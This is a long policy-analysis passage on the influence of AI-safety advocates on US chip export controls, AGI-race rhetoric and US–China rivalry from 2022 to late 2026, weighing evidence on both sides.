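Prominent safety advocates immediately opposed the recommendation. Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against the uncontrolled development of AI, wrote the next day that "an AGI race is a suicide race" (*Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, 2024).

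In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, published a longer case against the proposal, *Superintelligence Strategy*, with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. According to Fortune (2025), they argued against a government-backed push for AGI and proposed deterrence, transparency and international cooperation instead. The opposition is hard to attribute to safety advocates alone, because Schmidt had chaired NSCAI and Wang ran the defence contractor Scale AI.

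Two other critics, Chessen and Martell (2025), agreed in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* that American leadership in AGI was vital but thought the Manhattan Project was too narrow a model. They preferred something like the Apollo programme, which involved much more of society.

A few people worried about safety did see advantages in government control. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests that private companies may be unable to keep very powerful AI safe and secure. It cites a RAND report which found that a company might need its own government's help to stop a determined foreign government from stealing its models. Such arguments favour centralising AGI development, possibly at a slower pace, but they could also be used by someone who wanted to centralise it to go faster.

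### From Gladstone AI to the Genesis Mission

In *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), Gladstone AI, a company that had advised the State Department on the dangers of advanced AI, examined how a government project might work. The report lists the commission's recommendation among "growing calls" for government involvement. It warns that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated all the leading American laboratories, and that a national project would be hard to set up and protect.

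It also gives a short history of the idea. People in Silicon Valley had discussed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence "for years", and the idea "hit the mainstream" with Aschenbrenner's essay. This supports giving him some credit for popularizing the idea, but not for inventing it. Gladstone AI published in spring 2025 after twelve months of work on the subject, so it must have started around when the essay came out, or slightly before.

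Congress does not appear to have enacted either part of the commission's recommendation by late 2026. The commission can be influential, and Kuiken told ChinaTalk that it was the source of the idea for the BIOSECURE Act, a bill to restrict Chinese biotechnology companies. But by the following year he was campaigning for a single agency to run export controls and sanctions. That is the first item in USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025), which he helped to write. Until Congress acts on the AGI proposal, any influence the advocates had on it is on the debate and not on policy.

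The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025, is the closest the government has come to such a project. The order compares the mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. It directs the Energy Department to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into one platform for training AI models that speed up research. In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

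Despite the comparison, the Genesis Mission is meant to use AI for science, in fields such as energy and materials, and the order doesn't set AGI as a goal. The order also doesn't give AI suppliers a DX rating or create the multiyear contracting authority that the commission wanted, which only Congress could grant. AI companies have kept developing their most advanced models themselves, mostly with private money.

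## Policy after safety-linked officials left government

Donald Trump returned to the presidency on 20 January 2025. Buchanan, Chhabra and their colleagues left the White House, and David Sacks, a technology investor hostile to the safety movement, became its AI adviser. One would expect the chip controls to weaken if they had depended on safety-linked officials, and a Republican administration to keep them if hawks would have imposed them anyway.

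The change of administration is a poor natural experiment for judging the influence of safety-linked officials, because much else changed besides their departure. Trump wanted a trade deal with Beijing, Nvidia had become the most valuable company in the world, and China had learned to use its control over the supply of rare earths, a group of metals needed for magnets and weapons, as leverage. The government also lost export-control specialists with all kinds of views. According to The Wire China, the Bureau of Industry and Security lost at least 30% of the staff who worked on export-control policy and licence applications through cuts and resignations.

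The National Security Council lost its specialists too. In April 2025 Trump dismissed David Feith, who ran the technology directorate, after a meeting with the far-right activist Laura Loomer. Trump had appointed Feith only months earlier. The administration later closed the directorate, which had driven the controls under Biden, and replaced it with a supply-chain security team. One former official compared the result to "a nonproliferation regime with no physicists". Because the government lost people who understood chips as well as people who worried about AI, a simple comparison of policy before and after they left can't separate the effects of the two losses.

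Comparing the controls with one another is more useful, because the same president and trade talks affected them all. The interviews and policy papers suggest that safety-linked officials mattered most for the ban on AI chips and least for the equipment controls. If so, the chip ban should have weakened more than the equipment controls after those officials left, and on the whole it did.

| Control | January 2025 | Early December 2026 |
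|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's best chips (the Blackwell generation) | Restricted | Still restricted |
| H200 and similar chips | Licences normally refused | Case-by-case review |
| H20, a weaker chip designed for China | No licence needed | Licence needed |
| Chipmaking equipment | Restricted | Restricted, with added licences for foreign-owned factories in China |
| Remote use of chips by Chinese companies | Not covered | Licence needed for large data centres |
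| Chip sales to other countries | Diffusion Rule due to apply from May 2025 | Older licence rules, extended to five more countries |

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule a week before it left office, because officials feared that China was buying chips through countries such as the United Arab Emirates. The rule divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy American AI chips almost freely, while China and other countries under a US arms embargo remained barred from buying them. Most other countries faced a limit on the total computing power they could import, although trusted data-centre operators could apply to exceed it. The rule also required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations.

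This export control looks more like compute governance than any of the others. It rationed computing power by country and used the same threshold as the 2023 executive order that RAND's staff had helped draft. The shared threshold is only moderate evidence of the advocates' influence, because by 2025 it was the government's own number and any official could have copied it.

Little is public about who wrote the rule. Buchanan and Chhabra were still in the White House, but The Wire China identifies only Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official, as having worked on it. Horowitz said that having more American chips abroad means more of them will reach China, but that restricting sales could leave markets for Chinese companies to fill. He also recalled a "bipartisan consensus" at the end of 2024 that diversion to China was the biggest risk, so hawks had their own reason to want a rule like this.

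Nvidia called the rule a "regulatory morass, drafted in secret". In May 2025 Sacks wrote that it had to be repealed if America was to win the AI race. Five days later the Commerce Department announced its repeal, before companies had to comply with the main requirements. The rule gave the advocates almost no lasting influence on policy, whatever part they had in it.

Part of the idea returned eighteen months later. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security restored older licence requirements for several groups of countries and, citing the risk of diversion, added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, according to Morrison Foerster. The new rule makes exceptions for buyers with American parent companies. The administration that issued it had denounced the Diffusion Rule, and its officials had no sympathy for the safety movement, but they faced the problem Horowitz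 described and adopted a similar control. This suggests that some control on third countries was likely with or without the advocates, but that the system of national limits was not.

### From the H20 to the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 chip to comply with Biden's rules, and the safety-linked officials left office without having restricted it. The Trump administration restricted it in April 2025. An official later told The Wire China that the administration had controlled "a chip that was previously uncontrolled", while former Biden officials insisted that they would eventually have done the same. For three months, US policy on AI chips was stricter than it had been under the safety-linked officials, who had been accused of inventing it.

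Trump dropped the block in July, after Jensen Huang's personal lobbying, and in August he announced that Nvidia and its competitor AMD would pay the government 15% of their revenue from such sales. According to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave a strategic reason for selling, which was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack".

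This is a cruder version of Khan and Flynn's 2020 plan to keep China dependent on imported chips. By 2025 Khan opposed this approach. Asked about a plan to sell China a weakened version of Nvidia's next chip, he told The Wire China that unlimited sales would be "tantamount to canceling the chip control policy", because buyers could make up for weaker chips by buying more of them.

In December 2025 Trump went further and allowed sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. In January 2026 a Bureau of Industry and Security rule replaced near-automatic refusal with case-by-case review for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory, and Biden's officials had hurried to keep the H100 out of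 China in 2022. The January rule therefore reversed the part of the original policy for which those officials were most responsible.

Measured by approvals, the reversal was large. According to House Foreign Affairs Committee figures reported in PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026), the Bureau had approved 879,868 of these chips for companies with Chinese ties by 11 May 2026, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon has linked to the Chinese military.

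Far fewer chips seem to have reached China than were approved for sale. Nvidia said that less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in the second quarter of 2026 came from H200 sales there, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). The company stopped shipping H200s to China in November. The effect of the advocates' departure would therefore look large if measured by licences but small if measured by shipments.

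### What the administration kept

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended new export controls on components for chipmaking equipment and did not call for removing existing controls. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said the most advanced chips must stay out of China. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, publicly agreed that her company's best products "should be export controlled", while also arguing for selling more abroad.

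The equipment controls held up best. In August 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that Intel, Samsung and SK Hynix would need individual licences to ship tools to their own factories in China, and it applied a similar restriction to TSMC. Hawks had begun these controls before CSET's analysts entered government, and their survival did not depend on the safety movement.

One hawkish measure did not survive, which weakens the pattern slightly and shows that the president could trade away even controls with a purely hawkish origin. In May 2025 the Trump administration imposed controls on chip-design software, as McCaul and Cotton had urged in 2021, but it did so in retaliation for China's limits on rare earths. Staff at the Bureau of Industry and Security had no part in drafting the controls. The administration lifted them in July, when Beijing agreed to resume some rare-earth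 sales.

### Congress and the chip bills

Congress moved in the opposite direction from the president. In 2025 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, tried to add his GAIN AI Act, which would have put American chip customers first, to the annual defence bill. Nvidia lobbied against the Act with White House support, and negotiators dropped it. Banks later told Huang at a hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat it.

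Banks returned in 2026 with the AI OVERWATCH Act, and in July he got it into the Senate's version of the next defence bill, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). That month, Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026) reported that two other bipartisan bills would join it in the defence bill.

| Bill | Lead senator | What it would do | Position on 4 December 2026 |
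|---|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Jim Banks | Give American customers priority for the best chips | Dropped from the 2025 defence bill |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Jim Banks | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months; limit remote access; give Congress 30 days to block other licences | Cleared for the 2026 defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Tom Cotton | Require location tracking or inventory checks for chips sent abroad | Cleared for the 2026 defence bill |
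| MATCH Act | Pete Ricketts | Give allies 150 days to match US limits on chipmaking equipment | Cleared for the 2026 defence bill |

The chip measures had broad support in Congress. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version of the Chip Security Act 42–0 in March 2026, and the Democratic leader in the Senate, Chuck Schumer, co-sponsored the MATCH Act. On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, backed the measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed. None is law yet, and Nvidia's success in 2025 shows that a measure can be dropped late in the process.

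Safety-funded groups had some part in this. The Horizon fellow in Banks's office may have worked on the GAIN AI Act. In 2024, before Cotton introduced his bill, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, funded by safety-motivated donors, published a study of how to verify the location of AI chips. Anthropic was the only large AI company that did not join the industry's campaign against the legislation. A trade association whose members include Nvidia, OpenAI and Google had asked congressional leaders in September to keep Cotton's bill out of the defence package.

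The committee voted 42 to 0, so it didn't need a think tank to persuade its last few members. If the groups made a difference, it was probably to the design of the bills. Hawks usually ask for a ban or a longer list of restricted companies. A requirement that each chip be able to report its location is more likely to come from people who study how to monitor computing power.

The bills are also good evidence that the ban on AI chips no longer depends on safety-linked officials. The Republican letters of 2020 and 2021 did not ask for such a ban, but by 2026 Banks, Cotton and Ricketts wanted to write one into law against the wishes of a Republican president. ChatGPT and its successors probably explain much of this change. The 2022 rule may also explain some of it, because once a restriction exists, lifting it looks like a concession to China. If so, the advocates' influence continued after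 they left government, but nobody has yet found a way to separate it from the effect of better AI.

### Export controls on Anthropic

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Lutnick used export controls to order the American company Anthropic to keep Fable 5, which it had released three days earlier, and the more powerful Mythos 5 from all foreign nationals. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's non-citizen employees. Anthropic took both models offline for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known use of export-control powers of its kind.

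The reports agree on what happened but differ on the government's motive. According to the technology site 9to5Mac, an administration official told Axios that another company's claim to have bypassed the safeguards on Mythos had alarmed the government. Officials had already tried and failed to stop the release. But WIRED writes that Lutnick imposed the controls on Anthropic "to bring them to heel". The government may have had both motives. Commerce staff spent weeks negotiating stronger safeguards with the company, which would have been unnecessary if the only aim had been to punish it. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

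In a statement quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent process set out in law. Alstott and Matheny had asked for a similar power in 2023 and did not get it. An administration hostile to their movement later used an export law to keep two models off the market for 18 days.

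The episode shows that officials with no link to AI safety will restrict a model when they see a security threat. It doesn't show that the advocates were irrelevant, because Anthropic's warnings about what Mythos could do to computer systems had helped make the threat credible.

### Nvidia, rare earths and the president

Nvidia's lobbying is the most popular explanation for the looser chip controls, and it fits several of the events. Huang had direct access to Trump, who began calling the H20 "obsolete", a word two analysts traced to Nvidia's private talking points. The company also wanted the repeal of the Diffusion Rule and the defeat of the GAIN AI Act, neither of which was an obvious concession to Beijing.

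Nvidia had wanted the same things under Biden but mostly failed to get them. China's share of its revenue fell from 21% in 2022 to 13% in 2024. A former senior Commerce official said the company had "wanted no line to be drawn" and might have had more success arguing over where the line should go. Its lobbying worked only under a president who would make the decision himself.

The trade talks explain the reversal on chip-design software much better than lobbying does. They may also explain part of the H200 decision, which came after China announced broad controls on rare earths in October 2025 and Trump discussed chips with Xi Jinping at a summit that month. The two causes are almost impossible to separate for the H20, because Huang's lobbying and the rare-earths deal both culminated in July 2025 and either might have been enough.

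November 2026 provides a partial test. Huang resigned amid questions about his relationship with an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company whose computing power Chinese firms use remotely, and Nvidia's board later reinstated him. That same month, the administration restricted remote access under a rule written by the Treasury and the National Security Council. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also managed trade relations with China, so trade talks did not rule out tighter controls. Circumstances had changed because Nvidia had become a political liability and Congress was preparing to investigate. Yet Trump telephoned Huang twice during his absence (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*), and Bessent said no further restrictions were needed.

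Trump's own preferences therefore seem to be the main cause, and Nvidia and Beijing both took advantage of them. Closing the technology directorate made it easier for him to act on those preferences. In 2023 the White House had overruled the Commerce Department's attempt to loosen the chip threshold, but in 2025 nobody could do the same. WIRED found that the departments still hardly coordinated on AI in mid-2026, and a senior White House official described the debate as "an argument with ten sides".

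Safety-linked officials probably could not have prevented the H200 decision even if they had stayed. Trump had dismissed the director he chose himself, and would probably have overruled or removed anyone who opposed a deal he wanted. Their absence therefore explains less of the decision than it first appears to. This suggests that a ban on AI chips needs either a president who wants it or determined staff whom the president trusts. In 2022 former CSET analysts happened to be those staff, and by 2026 Congress was trying to make the ban independent of both the president and his staff.

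### Race language without the advocates

Talk of an AI race with China continued after safety-linked officials left government. The cover of the AI Action Plan reads "Winning the Race", and people who disagreed about almost everything else kept using the phrase. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* called it an "all-purpose card" after a September 2025 conference where speakers used it to defend opposite policies.

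| Speaker | What the race was an argument for |
|---|---|
| David Sacks, then White House adviser | Repealing the Diffusion Rule |
| Sriram Krishnan, White House adviser | Measuring success by American companies' market share |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Refusing to sell advanced chips to China |
| Senator Ted Cruz | Putting competition with China ahead of safety regulation |
| Senator Chuck Schumer | Tightening the chip controls |
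| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Building the world's AI on American technology |

In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), his written testimony for a hearing about Nvidia chips that had ended up in China, Huang told senators that "America must win the global AI competition". Scott, who chaired the hearing, said in his opening statement that "losing this race is not an option". Both men assumed that the US had to win the AI race when they argued about whether Nvidia had put the country at risk.

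Senator Elizabeth Warren took a different position at that hearing. She wanted to "rein in unlimited development" of AI at home and keep American chips from the Chinese military (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Her position is close to that of safety advocates who support the controls as a way to gain time. It also shows that a politician can defend the controls without asking the United States to speed up AI development.

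The advocates' influence on talk of an AI race therefore looks much smaller than their influence on export controls. Such talk was common before CSET opened, and it flourished under officials who despised the safety movement. Some advocates, including Amodei, did use it, and they may have helped spread the belief that whoever has the most computing power will win. The Bureau of Industry and Security now writes of "super intelligence (SI) chips", a term that would have been odd in an export rule in 2022. But AI companies had been promising superintelligence to investors for years, so the term is poor evidence of who persuaded the government.

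### The campaign against effective altruism

In September 2026 the administration began attacking effective altruism by name. Leading figures in AI had just called for slower development, and Trump dismissed fears about the technology as a hoax. The Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Emil Michael, its head of research, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Sacks, who had left his post in March but still advised Trump, spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026).

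The administration complained that effective altruists would slow American AI down and let China win. In 2023, Davis had accused the same movement of pushing the United States into a cold war with China. The two charges mostly concern different policies. Davis was writing about chip exports, while the administration was angry about regulation of American developers. Someone who supports both the chip controls and strict rules at home, as Amodei does, can attract both complaints.

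Neither charge is strong evidence of how much the movement achieved. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) interprets the campaign as an attempt to discredit worry about AI before it turned into legislation. That gave officials a reason to exaggerate the movement's power and to treat a widespread concern as the doctrine of a small group. *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) also describes the administration as casting effective altruists as the enemy. The tactic does not seem to have worked, since a Politico poll taken around that time found that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

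There is also little evidence for the accusation in federal policy. Biden's executive order never stopped a release. As of September 2026, the longest delay the federal government had imposed on an American AI model was the one Lutnick ordered in June.

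## Effects on the US–China rivalry, in both directions

Critics can blame safety advocates for escalation only if the policies those advocates influenced made the rivalry more dangerous. The chip controls provoked retaliation from China and made cooperation on AI safety harder. But the controls also held back Chinese AI developers, which many advocates think makes the world safer. Other advocates spent the same years trying to calm the rivalry.

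### Minerals and rare earths

China retaliated most clearly by restricting exports of minerals that American factories need. According to the Swedish National China Centre's *China's mineral export restrictions* (2025), the restrictions of 2023 and 2024 were mainly a response to US controls on chips and advanced computing, while those of 2025 were mainly part of the tariff war.

| Date | Chinese measure | Main trigger |
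|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium | US chip controls |
| August 2024 | Licences for antimony | US chip controls |
| 3 December 2024 | Ban on sales of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States | US chip and equipment controls of the day before |
| 4 February 2025 | Restrictions on tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, indium and molybdenum products | US tariffs |
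| 4 April 2025 | Restrictions on seven rare earths | US tariffs |
| October 2025 | Much wider rare-earth restrictions | US restrictions on affiliates of listed companies, during the tariff war |

For two years after October 2022, China's response was fairly restrained, according to Trivium China's *China showcases its export control regime with new critical minerals curbs*. In December 2024, China banned sales of critical minerals to the United States, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls its first outright ban of this kind. The ban probably had little immediate effect, because Chinese customs data showed no exports of gallium or germanium to the United States in 2024 even before it took effect, Fortune (2024) reported. The 2023 licence requirement had apparently already stopped the trade.

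The rare-earth restrictions gave Beijing much more leverage. ORF America's *China's Critical Mineral Export Controls* lists the April 2025 restrictions as a response to tariffs, which safety advocates had nothing to do with. The escalation that October had mixed causes. According to Geopolitechs' *Chinese Top Trade Expert*, Cui Fan, a trade specialist at a Beijing university, connects it to the US decision on 29 September to expand its export controls. But the Trump administration made that decision after safety-linked officials had left, and the decision expanded the list of restricted companies rather than the limits on chips.

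Both governments later suspended their measures. On 9 November 2026, China extended its suspension by two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The US suspension also runs into January. China has also suspended the December 2024 ban until 27 January 2027 but still forbids sales to US military users, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

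Triolo, in The Cairo Review, counts the bans on minerals and rare earths together as retaliation for US controls. The dates suggest the chip controls explain the mineral bans well but the rare-earth restrictions only in part. The chip controls may have contributed indirectly to the rare-earth restrictions, because in November 2024, during the chip dispute and before the tariffs, China announced a new system for licensing goods with military uses.

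### China's own chips

Before 2023, Nvidia had at least 90% of the Chinese market for AI chips. By 2025, domestic companies had nearly 41%, about half of it Huawei's, according to Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026). Chan describes a "Manhattan Project-like program" to make nearly every part of the chip supply chain in China. The country's latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome the US controls.

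China wanted self-reliance well before the October 2022 rule. Allen's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* treats the Trump administration's action against ZTE in April 2018 as the turning point. In 2019, the memory-chip maker YMTC and its suppliers put more than 800 people to work on replacing American technology, before any significant US controls applied to the company. Allen also points out that wanting to replace foreign technology doesn't guarantee success. China came to dominate solar panels without export controls, and its chip industry has not progressed fastest in the areas the United States restricted most. Chan gives the controls more weight, and thinks they have slowed Chinese AI in the near term but may speed up Chinese chipmaking later.

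The shift in the AI-chip market is the effect most relevant to the advocates, because they had the most influence on the AI-chip ban. Huawei and its rivals gained customers after Nvidia lost the right to sell its best chips in China, much as Matheny had warned in 2019. A China that no longer needs American chips also has less to lose in a confrontation, so the ban reduced the leverage that Khan and Flynn had wanted to keep.

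The controls may also have encouraged Chinese developers to use open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) counted how often developers copied language-model projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Around major US policy events, weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for American ones. This is only an association, and the Chinese government had promoted open-source software before the controls. If the controls did contribute, that is awkward for safety advocates, because nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.

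### Talks on AI safety

Triolo's most serious charge is that US policy has blocked an international agreement on AI safety, since no agreement can work without China. In The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, and the researcher Kristy Loke give two examples of damage. The international network of government AI safety institutes left China out, and the United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on the Entity List. In 2019 the academy had published principles calling for avoiding a "malicious AI race". Both decisions made cooperation harder, but neither was part of the ban on AI chips.

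Talk of a race also did some harm. Samm Sacks was at a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025 when the Trump administration released its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. She told Transformer that one Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safeguards. The administration was hostile to the safety movement, so it is difficult to blame the advocates for this harm.

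The US and China stayed in official contact while the controls were in force. They discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In 2026, according to Transformer, the two governments were considering official talks on AI led by Bessent. The controls may have made such talks rarer or less frank, but nobody knows what the talks would have achieved without the controls.

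Triolo also fears a war over Taiwan. He argues that Beijing might act against the island when it otherwise would not if it thought American companies were close to building AGI with Taiwanese chips. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a simulation in Paris in which the American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator ruled that this had made an invasion more likely. This ruling is weak evidence of what Beijing would do, though the players included former officials and AI researchers.

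### Whether China is racing to AGI

Ó hÉigeartaigh argues in the 2025 paper "The Most Dangerous Fiction" that if China is not trying to build AGI first, American efforts to win a race could start one. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he writes that the story of a US–China race, told mostly in the West, began as a fiction and in important ways remains one. The story would be true only if both countries were trying to win. He argues that the existing race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

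Chinese policy documents largely support him. The AI+ Initiative, which Transformer calls China's most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through existing industries, mainly to help the economy and cope with demographic change. The government has also made no concerted attempt to centralise the country's computing power, which a state AGI project would probably require. Spending figures also support his view. Chan reports that Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

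There is serious evidence on the other side:

- The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI.
- Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI was a "strategic technology" and urged officials to master high-end chips, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. He also warned of "unprecedented risks".
- The five-year plan released in March 2026 says China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The wording is cautious, but AGI is now in a national plan.
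- A country that meant to compete for AGI later would first need its own supply of advanced chips, which China is trying hard to build.

In a paper for the Hoover Institution (2026), the historian Niall Ferguson describes a "barely controlled" race between the two superpowers. China certainly competes with the United States in AI, but the public evidence that its government is racing to build AGI is much weaker. A secret programme, however, would not appear in a published plan.

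Some of the sceptical literature comes from a small group of people. Ó hÉigeartaigh also co-wrote the article in The Wire China and *When the Chips Are Down*. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) likewise doubt that a race is under way, and both worked on *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. More persuasive support comes from the blogger Scott Alexander, who favours the chip controls and wants the United States to stay ahead. He still thinks Chinese leaders don't really believe in superintelligence, because if they did, they would worry more about being a year or two behind.

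China's lack of interest in an AGI race could be partly an effect of the controls. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that Chinese laboratories have too few advanced chips and too little capital to justify betting everything on scale. But China's preference for practical uses of AI is older than the controls. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told the magazine that the AI+ plan closely matches how the Communist Party saw AI six years earlier.

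### The American lead in compute

Supporters of the controls think they were worth the cost because they widened the American lead. Scott Alexander (2025), in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, estimated that the United States had about ten times as much computing power as China, which he considered equivalent to a lead of one to two years. He cited projections by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, of how much more computing power the United States would add than China in 2026:

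| Scenario | US additions compared with China's |
|---|---|
| Controls with no smuggling | 31 times |
| Controls with smuggling at the usual rate | 10 times |
| Large sales of advanced chips to China | About 2 times |

By comparison, Alexander thought the safety laws under discussion would add 1–2% to the cost of training a model. A company that could have trained a model ten times as large as China's best could then train one about 9.8 times as large. If his figures are roughly right, chip sales matter far more to the American lead than safety regulation.

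Chinese executives have confirmed that the controls hurt. Allen quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, as saying in July 2024 that the company's problem was the bans on advanced chips and never money. In May 2025 a vice-president of Tencent's cloud business said that tighter controls would widen the gap with the United States in the short term. Neither man had reason to make American policy look effective, though both had some reason to exaggerate the harm if they wanted help from their government.

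Allen goes further. He thinks that without the controls, China might have built the first cluster of a million AI chips. At the prices he gives, $25,000 to $60,000 a chip, the chips alone would cost $25 billion to $60 billion. That is about Alibaba's three-year AI budget, so China would have needed several companies or the state to pay for it. Even without the controls, the United States would probably have had a large lead because its companies spend so much more.

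The US lead in compute has also put American models less far ahead than Alexander's estimate implies. In April 2026 Chan estimated that the best Chinese models were "several months or more" behind the American ones. Chinese developers had kept up by using more efficient methods, smuggling chips, renting computing power abroad and training on the outputs of American models.

Even a long lead helps safety only if someone uses it to be careful. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that Aschenbrenner's version of this argument assumes both that Washington would care enough about safety to slow down and that China would not start a war to stop the United States from reaching superintelligence first. Trump's reaction to the September 2026 calls for slower development suggests that his administration, at least, would not slow down.

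### Whether export controls count as AI safety

In a 2026 post, "Why We Shouldn't Call Export Controls 'AI Safety'", the writer Zilan Qian argued that Americans who equate the two harm the cause of AI safety in China and elsewhere. Her examples included American researchers who assumed that Chinese people they met would support their work on export controls. A Chinese researcher who hears that "AI safety" includes keeping chips from China has good reason to distrust the next American who proposes collaborating on it.

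*Export Controls Are AI Safety*, a reply in the newsletter Silicon Ranch, accepts the examples but rejects the conclusion. It argues that existential risk rises as more people gain control of powerful AI, and that export controls keep that number down. It faults the researchers for overlooking that Americans and Chinese can agree on this and still disagree about who should be in control. The reply compares the controls to nuclear non-proliferation, which countries have combined with cooperation on the safety of nuclear power.

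The comparison leaves out that most countries without nuclear weapons agreed by treaty not to acquire them and were promised help with nuclear energy in return. China neither agreed to the chip controls nor got anything in return.

The more convincing part of the reply is that some organisations can work on restrictions while others cooperate with China. RAND works on export controls, while Concordia AI and METR, an American group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, lead the work with Chinese developers. Even supporters of the controls can sometimes cooperate too. Triolo reports that people from RAND and Anthropic joined Chinese researchers at a 2025 meeting in Singapore to agree on priorities for safety research, although no leading Chinese AI company attended.

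The two writers disagree less than the titles of their articles suggest. The reply concedes that the controls hamper cooperation somewhat, and that today's frontier models don't seem so dangerous that holding back Chinese ones is clearly necessary. It suggests refusing to sell chips to China but letting Chinese companies rent computing power under supervision. US policy has since moved the other way, restricting remote access while considering some chip sales case by case.

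### Advocates who tried to lower the tension

Some of the advocates' work made a race look less necessary. In December 2019 Ashwin Acharya and Zachary Arnold of CSET estimated that the Chinese government was spending a few billion dollars a year on AI research, not the tens of billions that some Americans had assumed. In June 2023 Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding argued in *Foreign Affairs* that Chinese language models lagged well behind American ones, and that fear of China was a poor reason to leave AI unregulated. Toner was then on OpenAI's board. In 2025 she wrote an essay against relying on non-proliferation to prevent misuse of AI.

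*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) argues that leaders who wrongly believe they are in an arms race, or who think their rival is closer than it is, may take risks they would otherwise avoid. The paper says Western observers have tended to overestimate Chinese progress, and cites CSET's research as an example of how to assess it properly. But CSET's studies of the chip supply chain could support both sides of the argument. They showed how far ahead the United States and its allies were, which was a reason for calm, and also where they could put pressure on China.

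Advocates also supported unofficial talks. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in October 2023, brought together Western and Chinese scientists, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, they proposed limits on AI systems, including that none should copy itself without human approval. Max Tegmark organised the Singapore meeting in 2025. In July 2026 the podcaster Nathan Labenz spent two weeks in China, and afterwards he disputed the common American claim that China doesn't care about AI safety in The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*.

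Showing that this work changed policy is at least as hard as showing that CSET's papers produced the chip controls. The USCC cited CSET's more sceptical findings but still recommended a race to AGI. But if an official read that China was behind and dropped a plan for a crash programme, there would be very little evidence of it.

### Why the sign is disputed

If the advocates brought the ban on AI chips forward by 18 months, they also brought forward its harms and benefits, so any assessment of their effect, whether by a critic or a defender, needs to include both China's retaliation and the American lead. Their attempts to calm the rivalry are a separate contribution, to the extent that those attempts worked.

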